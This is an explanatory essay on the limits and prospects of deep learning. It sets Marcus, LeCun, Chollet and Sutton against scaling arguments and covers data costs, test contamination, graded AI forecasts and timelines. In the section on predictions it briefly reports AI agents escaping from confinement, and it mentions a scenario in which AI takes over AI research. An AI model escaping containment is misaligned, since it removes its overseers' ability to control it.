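This happened because the last binary digit of every even number is 0 (14 is 1110, while 15 is 1111). Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to the last input digit, which was always 0 in training, never changed. The network also learned to output 0 as the last digit every time. Adding units and layers made no difference.

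The examples also fit two rules equally well: "repeat the number" and "repeat the number but make the last digit 0". People prefer the first because it is simpler. A network that used the same weights for every digit would also learn the first rule, so the failure comes from this architecture's built-in assumptions, as did the squaring network's failure at x = 3.

A current language model given 2 → 2, 4 → 4 and 12 → 12 will continue with 15 → 15. Marcus could reply that its training data included many examples of odd numbers and copying, so the training range has grown but the model still can't go beyond it. This reply is hard to refute in general, since almost any new problem resembles something in a large enough collection of text. But it is becoming less useful as an objection, because staying inside the training range is not much of a limitation if that range covers private games and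 famous open problems.

Most of the other failures in Marcus's 2018 paper have disappeared. He wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an idea from a definition, such as the definition of a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. He also doubted that it could help much with questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now handle both easily. But Marcus had qualified nearly all his points with "thus far", and he was describing existing systems more than predicting the limits of later ones.

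Marcus's worry about reliability has lasted better. In one experiment he cites, adding a single misleading sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems from 75 to 36 per cent. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, makes a similar complaint about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat professionals, but at first it could play only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players cope with a new map. Current models are much better at unfamiliar games. Marcus says the key question about GPT-6 Astra is how robustly it can model new situations, and high scores on small, regular games don't settle that.

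### Is text enough to learn about the world?

LeCun thinks that a system can't learn how the physical world works by predicting words. Writers leave out most of what they know about how objects behave, because readers already know it. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes per second. That comes to 115 trillion bytes, hardly any of it language, which is about as much data as the text that a large language model learns from.

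Predicting video has problems too. Suppose a pencil balanced on its tip is equally likely to fall left or right. A network that minimises the squared error of each pixel will predict the average of the two outcomes, a picture with a faint pencil on each side, which never occurs in reality. LeCun wants the network to predict a more abstract description, such as "the pencil is lying on the table", which is correct either way.

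Language models avoid this problem because they output probabilities and can give each outcome 50 per cent. Many current models also learn from pictures, video and sound, so "predicting words" no longer describes their training. Models also evidently learn some physics from text. For example, they can correctly answer another of Marcus's test questions, which asks whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

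But knowing facts about objects is different from handling them. There is still little evidence that general models can control robots well, so LeCun's objection is less settled than Chollet's. His objection also concerns what networks should predict. LeCun opposes neurosymbolic AI, which he has called "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. A rule that can only be true or false has no slope for gradient descent to follow, though researchers can avoid this problem by allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

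### Learning from experience

Sutton, whom critics of Marcus often cite, has his own doubts about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say, not to predict what will happen in the world. He also argued that they have no goal of their own by which to judge whether an action worked, and that they stop learning once people start using them.

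Reinforcement learning addresses part of this, because a model that earns a reward for each correct proof learns from its own attempts. Notes and in-context learning help a deployed model adapt, and Cursor has shown that frequent updates to the weights are practical. But no current system learns a job over several months the way a new employee does. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor, and that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Sutton believes neural networks can acquire these abilities with better training algorithms.

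### The case for scale and general methods

The main argument for deep learning is that networks keep improving, often at a predictable rate, as their size, data and computation increase. Suppose the part of a language model's loss that training can still remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation then removes 11 per cent of it, and a thousand times as much removes 29 per cent. Even a tiny drop in average loss can reflect a whole new skill. For example, if only one token in 10,000 requires multiplication, learning to multiply barely changes the average.

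Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, identifies four sources of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and better software for agents. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. The software for agents is partly ordinary code, so Marcus can credit the same progress to hybrid systems, which combine such code with neural networks.

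In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes how fast language models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they struggled with school competitions, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

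The same methods also work in unrelated fields. The transformer was designed for translation, but it also works well for continuing text and producing images. Developers first trained reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found that the models had also improved in other subjects. These results are hard to explain if each kind of problem needs its own kind of learner. They also fit Sutton's lesson, since nobody had to rewrite the transformer's rules for each subject.

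Yet the lesson is easy to overstate, because people have put a lot of work into the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Patel points out that machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in the subjects, so the method is still general, but it takes more than adding computation.

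### Data, cost and contaminated tests

If each further 11 per cent reduction in loss needs ten times as much computation, as the formula used to support scaling implies, scaling alone will eventually become unaffordable. The supply of useful text is also limited. Developers have responded with artificial data, reinforcement learning and more efficient methods, so the amount of human text alone no longer sets the limit. There is no guarantee, however, that such improvements will continue.

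A method could lead to general intelligence and still lose its investors' money, so whether the investment pays is a separate question. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, says that AI is neither reliable enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify what companies spend on it. Revenue has grown very quickly. According to Todd, the combined annual rate for OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July 2026, though that figure doesn't measure profit.

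Test scores can mislead when the questions or their answers were in the training data. Private tests reduce this risk, and open problems mostly avoid it because they have no known answer to copy. But when models began solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of the solutions closely resembled published work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis couldn't be copied this way, because no proof is known.

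Marcus doubts that the success of the Riemann proof will spread far. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and they relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people had spent years writing. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. The proof is also 250,000 pages long and, as far as he knows, has introduced no new techniques. He compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which relied on brute force and led to little else.

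He is right that Lean gave Claude an advantage it wouldn't have in most jobs. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude can also program, translate and tutor. Patel quotes a related point from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that a great deal is possible without that ability, since the models have solved a Millennium Prize problem without it.

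### The record of predictions

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of respondents doubted that neural networks alone would match or surpass human intelligence. According to Scientific American, most thought that this would also take a lot of symbolic AI. The survey is evidence of what informed people believed before the results of 2026. Respondents may also have interpreted "alone" differently, since they could have counted Claude Code as either a neural network or a hybrid.

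Researchers have a poor record of predicting AI's progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

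Optimists have been wrong too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August, five had reached their deadlines and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The table includes some of these predictions and others from both sides.

| Prediction | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton) | 2016 | It did not |
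| No amount of data will let deep learning turn product descriptions into code (Chollet) | 2017 | Language models do this routinely |
| Deep learning may be approaching a wall (Marcus) | 2018 | Progress continued, increasingly with added tools |
| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | 2024 | It was not |
| AI will solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054 (median researcher) | 2024 | It did so in 2026 |
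| AI will score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 2025 | It had scored 94 per cent by September |

The list is skewed toward bold predictions, because people remember them more than cautious ones. Todd's comparison is more systematic, though it covers only 18 months and includes his own forecasts. He found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on political questions, underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reasonable assumption would have been that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

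If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and keeps doubling, the next scores are 8, 16 and 32 per cent. A common mistake was to assume linear progress and expect 6 per cent next. Todd says he made this mistake until late 2025.

AI progress has been only somewhat slower than predicted by even the boldest detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. However, AI has so far had little effect on employment and economic output, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

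Some sceptics said in advance which results would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted two warning signs: AI agents escaping from confinement and AI solving Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he criticises people who respond by choosing a new test each time. Marcus, by contrast, has committed himself to a fixed test. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, and in September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

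### How soon?

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel thinks current models are still worse than people at almost everything. But AI research resembles the kind of mathematics they are good at, because a computer can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss or helps it master a new game sooner. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. If this continues, he expects AI researchers to discover the learning abilities that today's models lack.

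Patel's argument is weakest in its choice of measurements. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't exploit. Patel answered that several good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text. But a model can improve on that measure without getting better at editing video, so his forecast depends on whether progress in measurable work carries over to other work.

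Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will set off an explosion in its own abilities within three years using roughly the computers and data that already exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

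Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software can speed up research without many more computers and much more data. Neither bases his forecast on a limit to what neural networks can learn. If Patel is right, the system that reaches general intelligence may use a method that today's networks helped to invent, and people could then disagree about whether deep learning was the route or only helped to find it.
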